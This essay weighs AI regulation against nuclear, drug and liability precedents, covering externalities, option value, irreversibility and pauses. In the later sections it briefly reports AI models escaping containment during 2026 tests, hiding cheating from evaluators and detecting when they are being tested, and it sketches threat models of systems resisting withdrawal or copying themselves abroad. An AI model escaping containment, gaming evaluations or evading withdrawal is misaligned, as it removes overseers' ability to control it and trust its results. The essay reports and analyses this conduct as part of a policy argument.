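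They do give a share for one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and checks that interfered with construction, and about 30 percent to research and development, including a new design that needed thicker steel. The remaining 40 percent or so came from declining performance on site, which no rule directly required.

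The Institute for Progress essay applies the 30 percent to whole plants, but the building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. However, 30 percent could be too low even for the building. Productivity at nuclear sites fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally, and it dropped sharply just after Three Mile Island. New rules may well have caused some of that decline, which the researchers counted as a separate cause.

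*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model to compare a typical American plant of 1987 with a well-run one from the same year. It attributes 22 percent of the extra cost to the regulator, 41 percent to design and management, 26 percent to construction subcontractors and 11 percent to equipment suppliers. But the well-run plant also had to follow the safety rules, so the 22 percent excludes any costs those rules added to every plant. The model also assumes 4 percent interest, far below the rates of the 1980s.

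The highest estimate, from a 1980 study cited in the Institute for Progress essay, is that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent. The estimates cover different years and different parts of the cost, so they can't be averaged into one figure. Together they support the claim that regulation was a major cause of the rise, but not that it caused nearly all of it.

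### The deaths from burning coal instead

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

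The nuclear figure includes deaths from the two worst accidents. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima, in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation rather than radiation.

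The Chernobyl number is disputed. Applying the no-threshold model to the small doses that reached millions of Europeans gives much higher tolls, in some cases tens of thousands. Even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, the nuclear rate would be only about 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. The coal figure is probably too low for the world, because it comes from European plants with good pollution controls.

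Germany shows what can happen when a country closes reactors it has already built. Chernobyl's fallout had strengthened German opposition to nuclear power, and around 2000 the government agreed to phase it out by 2022. A later government extended the reactors' lives. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people protested, and the government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors within months and restored the 2022 deadline for the rest.

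Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced from 2011 to 2017 with and without the closures. They estimated that the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of that, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

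They then estimated that the additional pollution caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. The total cost was about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from those deaths. As a rough check, applying the European coal rate in the table to 28.5 terawatt-hours gives about 700 deaths from hard coal alone. Using a second method, based on air monitors near the plants, they valued the deaths at about half as much. In the published version, with data to 2019, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

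Closing the reactors also removed the risk of another Fukushima, an accident that may cost Japan as much as $750 billion. If the closures cost $12 billion a year, they would break even by preventing one such accident about every 60 years. For the ten reactors closed by 2017, that is one accident per 600 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale in roughly 20,000 years of operation. Even if the closures cost €3 billion a year, the accident rate would have to be several times higher than the historical one for them to break even.

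Still, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in 2015. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that people remember nuclear accidents vividly but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant, much as nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Libertarians quickly took up the result. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reported the 1,100 deaths from the study's early version. But the study examined a political decision to close working reactors, so it is weak evidence of how many lives looser rules for new reactors would save, especially where the alternative is now gas or solar power rather than coal.

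### The American reforms

American politicians of both parties now accept some of the critics' case. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for companies that apply to build advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the no-threshold model.

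The commission responded in July 2026 by proposing what Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls potentially its biggest revision of radiation protection since 1991. The proposal would keep the no-threshold model and the main dose limits for workers and the public, but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as requiring stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) argues that ALARA can add cost without a measurable gain in safety. The proposal would also raise the limits for radioactive releases, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

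Regulators can consistently keep the model and drop ALARA, but only if they accept that some harm below the limit is not worth the money to prevent. The Union of Concerned Scientists rejects that trade-off in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. Representative Diana DeGette, an original co-sponsor of the ADVANCE Act, told E&E News that she also opposes weakening standards "in the name of speed".

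In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), the nuclear engineer Katy Huff argues that weakening radiation rules without new evidence won't make nuclear power grow faster. The cost studies partly support her, since they attribute rising costs much more to redesign, supervision and poor productivity during construction than to radiation doses at working plants. A second proposal from the same day, described in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), would change licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites, so it seems more likely to affect what a new reactor costs. The commission planned to finish its new rules in November 2026.

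### The warning for AI

People who apply this history to AI say that fear of rare disasters can block a useful technology, and that the resulting deaths attract little attention. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) take this warning seriously. They think cheaper nuclear power would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and see a resemblance between old calls to regulate reactors and current calls to prevent speculative AI risks.

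A law that told AI companies to make their models as safe as they reasonably can would share ALARA's weakness, because a rich company can always afford another round of tests. New requirements during training could also waste expensive work. But companies train a model in months and can modify it afterward, while a utility may spend ten years building a plant. Mistakes in AI rules should therefore be cheaper to correct, if legislators are willing to do so.

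Winter and Bullock also use the nuclear analogy to argue that some regulation of AI will be necessary. Nuclear physics produced bombs as well as reactors, and hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy bombs. Winter and Bullock expect truly transformative AI to have military uses too. For now, they want governments to build expertise and legal powers without restricting development much. People who fear extinction from AI add that the calculation for Germany works because economists can estimate the cost of even a terrible reactor accident, and they deny that economists can do the same for superintelligence.

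Regulation was only one cause of nuclear power's decline. Costs were climbing well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, with data only to 1976, describes the industry's "rags-to-riches-to-rags story". Nordhaus argues that the earlier rise also followed new rules, but he agrees there were many causes. American utilities bought dozens of designs from four manufacturers, so builders had little chance to learn by repetition. Many contracts reimbursed contractors for whatever they spent, which gave them little reason to save.

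Poor management has hurt recent projects too. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) describes how the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, came to cost about $35 billion. Builders started before engineers had planned enough, few workers had ever built a reactor, and between 40 and 80 percent of some components failed their tests. Cheap gas is another obstacle. *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* (Kemp and Van Doren 2022), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, finds that at recent Western construction costs a new reactor struggles to compete with gas even when gas plants pay a carbon tax.

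South Korea and China also license their reactors, yet they brought costs down, partly by building similar designs repeatedly. Pielke concludes that stable rules matter a great deal, and he wants a law that would let American regulators order changes during construction only if they find a substantial hazard. The equivalent for AI would be to settle the tests before a company starts training a model and change them only if a serious new danger emerged. That would be harder than it is for reactors, because developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

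## The argument from harm to people who never consented

Supporters of AI exceptionalism say they can oppose strict rules for drugs and still want them for AI because a patient who takes an unproven drug mostly endangers himself, while a company that builds superintelligence may endanger everyone alive.

Yudkowsky states the principle in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. If a product endangers only customers who chose it and understand the risks, he would, "by strong default", leave the matter to the company and the customer. If it might kill someone nearby, as cigarette smoke can, he calls it a regional matter, where cities and countries can try different laws and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments have to negotiate treaties.

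By this rule, the FDA should not keep a drug from a dying patient who understands the risk. Superintelligence is different because nobody can move away from it. Yudkowsky writes that if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce a system that kills people everywhere else. He made the same point to politicians who wanted a national ban on new data centers. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

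A libertarian can therefore support AI controls without believing that officials understand AI better than they understand drugs. Harm to people who never consented gives the state a reason to act on AI that it lacks for most drugs, though it doesn't ensure that the state will act well.

Even for drugs, the rule supports the libertarian position less than it seems to. Patients often know a drug's risks only because the FDA makes companies run trials, so the rule could support compulsory testing and honest labels, as long as patients make the final choice. Thalidomide is a harder case because the children it deformed would have had no say even if every pregnant woman who took it had known the risks.

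### What a developer leaves out of its sums

In economic terms, the danger from AI is an externality. The owners of an AI company collect much of the gain from a new model, but if the model causes a worldwide disaster, nearly all the loss falls on other people.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, the value that Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gave for the maker of the Claude models. The other numbers in this example are invented. A new model would bring the company's owners $200 billion and everyone else $400 billion, but it has a 1 percent chance of instead causing a disaster that kills 100 million people and bankrupts the company. At $1 million per life, far less than economists usually assume, the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion.

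Owners: 99% × $200 billion − 1% × $1.5 trillion = a gain of $183 billion

World: 99% × $600 billion − 1% × $100 trillion = a loss of $406 billion

The owners should go ahead if they care only about their own money, although the world would be better off if they didn't. They would accept any chance of disaster up to about 12 percent, while the world should refuse anything above about 0.6 percent. The thresholds differ because the owners bear only 1.5 percent of the loss, not because they are reckless or misinformed.

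Developers would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but nearly all the people they put at risk are outside their companies. If a thousand people at a company accept a 1 percent chance of extinction, they can expect ten deaths among themselves and about 80 million among everyone else. Some may think the chance of great wealth, or of curing major diseases, is worth the risk to themselves, but the other eight billion people haven't agreed to take it.

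Competition weakens the incentive further. Yudkowsky says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. He also agrees with researchers who say that others would take their jobs if they quit. A developer that stops gives up all of its own gain but removes only a little of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), yet his company keeps building more capable models.

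### Why suing afterward would not be enough

Libertarians usually prefer liability to rules made in advance. A company that has to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but this works only if the company can pay.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if a court can order him to pay more than he has. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than that.

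Shavell's model shows how this reduces spending on safety. Let x be the cost of the precautions a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions, L the harm from an accident, and y the company's assets. If the company cares only about its average financial result:

best precautions for society: choose x to minimize x + p(x) × L

best precautions for the company: choose x to minimize x + p(x) × y

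In the example above, L is about 67 times y. The company will therefore spend another dollar on safety only if that dollar prevents at least $67 of expected harm. Making the company liable for the full $100 trillion would not change how much it spends on safety, because the owners already expect to lose everything in a disaster.

Victims might recover much less than $1.5 trillion, because the company's shares would collapse after a disaster. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It then raised $81 billion in its public offering, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Together, that is about $26 for each person on Earth. In its prospectus, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.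 *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. After an extinction, no plaintiffs or courts would remain.

Liability looks much better for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic's cash in October would have covered that sum six times over. A company that can pay such damages has good reason to avoid causing, say, a $20 billion cyberattack. The failure of liability for the very largest disasters therefore supports controlling those dangers in advance, but it is a poor argument for licensing every AI product.

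The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to extend liability to harms too large for anyone to compensate. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm of a kind that tends to accompany these uninsurable ones. The company would then pay for some of the risk it had created before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such smaller harms may be hard to find. Juries would also have to estimate how closely a modest accident was related to a catastrophe that had never happened.

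Safety rules don't solve the whole problem either. They can make a company take precautions, but they don't charge it for the risk that remains. Shavell argues that a company may therefore follow every rule and still do something it shouldn't do at all. People who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence can use this argument to favor a ban over safety standards.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things to consider when choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic harm from AI, the injurer's inability to pay and the victims' inability to sue both favor regulation. Knowledge probably favors liability, since developers know more about their models than officials do. Supporters of AI regulation therefore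 still have to answer libertarians who doubt that a regulator could write good rules.

### Drugs, germs, reactors, coal and apartments

If the rule is sound, it should also produce sensible results in other fields. Antibiotics are a hard case for people who want adults to be free to buy any drug. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which can spread to strangers and other countries. Yudkowsky's rule therefore makes antibiotics a subject for treaties. Critics of the FDA can still say that patients should choose their own cancer drugs, but they need an exception for antibiotics.

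The rule would allow more intrusive measures against infectious disease. Because a sick traveler can start an outbreak on another continent, governments could consider quarantines and compulsory vaccination, which many libertarians opposed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Taken literally, the rule would also allow a treaty against the common cold. We can use it to decide which level of government may deal with a danger, but not whether the danger is large enough to justify a law.

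Nuclear reactors fit the rule almost as well as AI does. Fallout from Chernobyl reached people across Europe who had never agreed to the risk. Shavell's example of a judgment-proof company is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains that the law makes only the operator liable, whether or not it was at fault, and limits what it owes. The paper argues that this limit matters less than it might seem, because no company can pay more than it has.

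So anyone who uses Shavell's argument for AI has to accept some strict rules for reactors. They can still say that even Fukushima's cost had a limit, and that the coal plants that replaced reactors killed more people. That reply may well be right, but it depends on the amount of harm, which the rule leaves out.

Coal smoke also kills people who never bought the electricity, and carbon dioxide warms the whole planet. The rule therefore supports climate treaties, which many libertarians dislike. Yudkowsky points out that blocking a single coal plant leaves the world a little cooler, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only postpone the disaster slightly. Because each ton of carbon adds a little harm, governments can tax it by the ton and let companies decide what to build. They can't do the same with superintelligence if the harm comes all at once.

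The argument is most awkward when applied to housing. A tall building affects neighbors who never agreed to it, which seems to justify regional control over building. Zoning boards already have that control, and Yudkowsky objects to the results. He could reply that his rule is about products that kill people, which apartment buildings rarely do. He could also say that local control is tolerable only when people can move elsewhere, and zoning makes moving expensive. People priced out of a city didn't consent to its zoning either.

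The consent argument can also justify more regulation within AI than rationalists want. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the company's prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which fall on people who never agreed to them. One case is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti proposes only a second public document about the risks to everyone else, but others could use the same reasoning to demand prior approval for fraud-detection software.

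Applying the rule to lost jobs would extend it even further. Workers replaced by AI suffer a real loss without consenting, but so did farmhands replaced by tractors. Economists usually treat losses that come through prices and competition differently from physical harm, because buyers who pay less gain what sellers lose. Without that distinction, the rule would let governments forbid almost any useful machine.

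To avoid these results, supporters need to limit the rule to cases where the possible harm is very large and liability or a tax can't deal with it. The rule then covers superintelligence, if the fears about it are correct, and excludes most drugs and all apartment buildings. It still covers reactors and dangerous germs, so AI is no longer the only exception.

### Restrictions also harm people who never consented

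John K. Clark, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, replied that everyone reading it will be dead within a century without AI, and "with AI maybe not". If advanced AI would cure cancer, a treaty that delays it will kill cancer patients who had no say in the treaty and couldn't escape it by moving, because it would apply everywhere. These deaths would belong to the invisible graveyard, like those caused by delays in drug approval.

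Yudkowsky says that people who resent a ban will survive, and that "they wouldn't actually survive otherwise." This reply answers Clark only if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the odds were lower, some patients might reasonably prefer to take the chance.

A libertarian might answer that killing someone differs from failing to save him. A factory may not poison its neighbors even if its medicines save people elsewhere, and nobody has a right to make others invent a cure. But a government that bans AI research uses force against people who are willing to help, rather than merely declining to help. Libertarians make the same complaint about the FDA.

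Consent can't settle whether governments should restrict AI, because some people will face a serious risk against their will either way. In the example above, people outside the company gained a total of $400 billion from a successful model. If they gained more than about $810 billion, the world would do better to accept the 1 percent risk. Supporters of restriction therefore have to estimate the value of the lost benefits, just as they ask drug regulators to do.

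### Whether AI can do this much harm

Under the rule, AI is a matter for treaty negotiation only if it can kill people across the planet. Someone who expects future models to be ordinary software, useful and sometimes faulty, can accept the whole rule and still leave decisions about most AI products to companies and their customers.

People inside the industry take the danger seriously, not just outsiders who dislike AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers quit in September, saying the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10 percent. These statements are stronger evidence of insiders' fear than of how likely extinction is, since there is no record of past superintelligences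 from which to calculate the odds. Companies also list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, though Mowshowitz thinks this one plays the danger down.

Supporters reply that the odds of disaster don't need to be high. In the worked example, a 0.6 percent chance was enough to make the project a bad bet for the world. But if any small chance of a worldwide disaster justified strict control, people could stop almost any new technology by describing how it might kill everyone. Supporters therefore need specific evidence that AI is more dangerous than other inventions people have feared. They point to models that have broken out of containment during tests and tried to hide cheating from evaluators. These incidents make a loss of control more plausible, but cheating on a coding test takes far less capability than killing people on every continent.

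## The argument from irreversible mistakes

Reactors and dangerous germs, like superintelligence, can harm people who did not consent to the risk. A second argument is meant to distinguish superintelligence from the other two. People can recover from a reactor accident and build a better reactor, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to build a better one.

Many safety rules began with a failure. Congress tightened the rules for testing drugs after thalidomide, and regulators tightened the rules for nuclear reactors after Three Mile Island. The first victims suffer terribly, but the people who come after them are safer. Opponents of strict regulation count on this process. They expect that if companies can try new things freely, some of those things will do harm, and customers, courts and engineers will then respond.

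The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that learning from mistakes cannot work for extinction. People learned to handle danger by living through plagues, earthquakes, world wars and accidents such as Chernobyl, all of which left most of humanity alive. With an existential risk, they can't "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". They have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it. Bostrom also doubted that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters would be good enough, which weakens the case for modelling an AI regulator on the FDA.

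Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created, because some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but they had to settle the question by calculation before the test, because if the fear was right, the test itself would cause the catastrophe. Bostrom's argument explains how to treat a danger like that, but it gives no reason to think AI is one.

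### Three projects with a single try

Yudkowsky develops the argument with examples from engineering and war in his May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A problem is one-shot in this sense if a large enough failure leaves no chance to try again.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Engineers had designed the lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers couldn't correct the mistake. AI companies similarly expect to retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves. Yudkowsky answers that a repair system can fail too, and then mistakes are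 again impossible to correct.

The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992, illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapors leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers on Earth and an excellent understanding of the physics, but they had never put that probe through 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

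The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and France fell. Some of the lessons the French had drawn from the First World War were wrong.

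Yudkowsky uses France's defeat in World War II to answer people who say that AI developers get many tries. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again the next day, but France could not lose the war and then rebuild the Maginot Line. He calls it a "fallacy of composition" to conclude that a whole project is recoverable because many of its parts are. A shoe company can design a bad shoe and try again, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business.

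His logic is sound, but one-shot attempts sometimes succeed. Many space probes work, and one reader pointed out that Germany's invasion also succeeded on a single try. Yudkowsky therefore needs a second claim, that people understand AI too poorly to get it right without practice. He says that aerospace engineers succeed partly because they attempt only projects that established science says should work. They would refuse if asked to build a contagious virus that stops aging, and he thinks superintelligence is more like the virus than the probe.

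He also thinks tests on weaker AI systems will mislead people about stronger ones. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would repay the ten. Similarly, an AI system that can't defeat humanity has little reason to try. Developers can safely experiment only on these weaker systems, but they need to know how a system would behave if it could win.

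### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem since the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in work published that year, showed that someone considering an action that can't be undone may gain by waiting to learn more. This gain, called option value, does not depend on a dislike of risk.

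A two-period example illustrates the argument, using invented numbers and a setup that follows Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A government must decide whether to allow a technology that nobody can withdraw later. Allowing it now brings $100 billion in the first period. The technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. In the second period, it brings another $400 billion if it is safe and costs $1 trillion if it is harmful. By then, researchers will know whether it is safe.

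Allow it now: $100 billion + 80% × $400 billion − 20% × $1 trillion = $220 billion

Wait, and allow it only if it is safe: 80% × $400 billion = $320 billion

Waiting is better by $100 billion, even though allowing the technology now looks like a good bet. An official who forgot that researchers would learn something in the meantime would expect to face the same gamble in the second period, so he would value waiting at only $120 billion and allow the technology now. Accounting for what researchers would learn raises the value of waiting by $200 billion, and this increase is the option value.

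Irreversible actions can still be worth taking. If the technology brought $250 billion in the first period instead of $100 billion, allowing it now would be worth $370 billion, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible actions are never worth taking.

The argument also requires that people learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without going ahead from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest before anyone cuts it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people could learn whether the technology in the example was safe only by using it, waiting would be worth $120 billion, and allowing the technology now would be better.

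A small trial would be better still. Suppose 5 percent of the economy uses the technology in the first period, and that is enough to reveal any danger:

5% × $100 billion + 80% × $400 billion − 20% × 5% × $1 trillion = $315 billion

A small trial that reveals a technology's danger while doing only a small part of the harm is almost as good as learning about the danger without any harm. Most technologies allow such trials, which is why trial and error works so well for them. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence does not, because a weak system won't reveal the danger and a strong one could kill everyone even if only one company used it.

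### How slowly to adopt a dangerous technology

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman extended this reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) to a technology that spreads across the economy. In their model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back to the old technology. The more capable the new technology is, the greater the harm.

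Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. An industry should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − h)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g and h are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The bracket is the total future loss to an industry that can't switch back. One term is the old technology's lost output. The other is the damage δ minus what the new technology still produces. Both are discounted at the rate ρ.

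In the main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using it would then be unable to stop, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, then under the formula only about 3 percent of industries should be using it after 20 years, 78 percent after 40, and all of them soon after that.

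If the new technology's advantage is 1.8 points a year instead, industries should adopt it more slowly. Only about 30 percent should be using it after 40 years, and full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because the harm grows along with the technology. It also reduces the loss from delay, because so much of the benefit lies far in the future.

This result is an economic argument for being more careful with AI because it is so promising. It holds only when the harm is large. If the damage to an industry would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth justifies more adoption, though still gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be the best choice if rules or other measures can prevent misuse.

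They also find, much as Shavell did, that companies adopt too early when they don't pay for all the harm they cause. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time while allowing it in others, which is much narrower than a worldwide halt. The model is about where companies use AI, though, so it is little help in deciding whether anyone should train a superintelligence. Even in its worst disaster the economy goes on producing, so the numbers would need rethinking for extinction.

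The model's most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and works out what happens if only real use reveals the harm. If people can also withdraw the technology, rapid adoption can be best, even with an expected loss in the first period, because it reveals the harm sooner. If they can't withdraw it, some of the case for caution still holds.

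Each model fits part of AI. Companies probably learn about mistakes in customer service or medical advice mainly through use, and they can usually withdraw a bad product, so Gans's assumptions fit those uses better. Learning through use is much more dangerous with a system that might resist being withdrawn. But Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption of learning in the lab also looks doubtful for such a system, because waiting another year reveals very little about whether a superintelligence would be safe if nobody builds one.

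In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course in which a regulator decides whether a new system may be released to the public immediately or must first go through a limited test. After the test, the regulator permits the release or withdraws the system. This works well if the test is informative, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would be for models that can detect when they are being tested.

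### Whether weaker systems teach enough

The long discussion under Yudkowsky's essay was mostly about this question. Several readers thought he was attacking a position that few safety researchers hold. They agreed that at some point a failure could be final, but disagreed about how much people could learn before then.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of a catastrophe nobody can undo, and that preparing with weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. People can study how to control those systems, use them for safety research, and strengthen the world's defenses. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks had argued years earlier that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at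 deception, which would give people a chance to catch them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI passes through five levels, each with a 5 percent chance of irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is about 23 percent. If lessons from earlier systems halve the risk at every level, the total falls to about 12 percent. But if nearly all of the danger lies at the last level and comes from something new there, success at the first four does little to reduce the total.

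Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied that people learn from weaker systems, only that they learn enough. One compared the dispute to asking whether a painter will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money. This is a fair answer to critics who say he ignores experiments, but it doesn't settle how much people learn from them. Another reader, drawing on forecasting research, said that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who expects one step to be crucially different has to explain why.

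Yudkowsky argues that a system able to defeat humanity faces different choices from one that can't, which makes a change in behavior plausible. But this doesn't show that every safety method would fail at that point, and neither do his three historical examples, since each involves a different kind of failure. The examples are much better evidence that the last step is dangerous than that it would almost certainly be fatal.

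Some critics hope that failures will come gradually enough for people to respond. Yudkowsky answers that the German army also crossed into France one battalion at a time, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defenses. Gradual failure helps only if people can correct a problem faster than it grows. A company might repair a faulty chatbot within days, but a system that copied itself onto computers in many countries could spread faster than governments could agree on a response.

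When models escaped from tests in 2026, the failures were recoverable. Developers discovered the escapes and could strengthen their safeguards before building more capable models, which is the kind of learning Marks has in mind. But they could learn only from the escapes they detected, and better containment for this year's models doesn't prove that it will hold a much smarter one. The escapes therefore support continued testing more clearly than confidence in the final step.

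Opponents of a pause add that researchers need advanced models to study, because theories written before such models existed were often a poor guide to them. If so, a ban on more capable models also slows safety research, and waiting loses some of its option value. A pause would be more useful if researchers could keep working with the best existing models and still had much to learn from them.

### Restrictions that nobody lifts

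Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observes that a 1958 pause in aboveground nuclear tests became a treaty five years later, and that bans on cloning humans have no end in sight. After Fukushima, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of its permanent phase-out. Barnett also notes an exception, the voluntary 1974 pause on combining DNA from different organisms, which scientists soon ended.

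Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might ban it openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or write rules so strict that they amount to a ban. He expects a pause to be extended by default because, if the fear is that an AI system might hide its intentions, no company can prove that its system is safe, perhaps for decades. Computers would also keep improving during a pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, giving governments another reason to extend it.

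A long pause would also become harder to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved about every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase in roughly a decade. Better software would speed this up. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, whose effects on politics and culture might outlast the pause.

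In the extreme case, a ban might last forever, and people would never build advanced AI. That could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it. Barnett doesn't think this is very likely, but he finds it odd that people who fear permanent losses would risk it. He also criticizes AI exceptionalism among effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with the rationalists. Many of them usually distrust government control of technology, and he found their arguments for making AI an exception unconvincing. He was more sympathetic to mandatory liability insurance and to licenses for deploying powerful systems.

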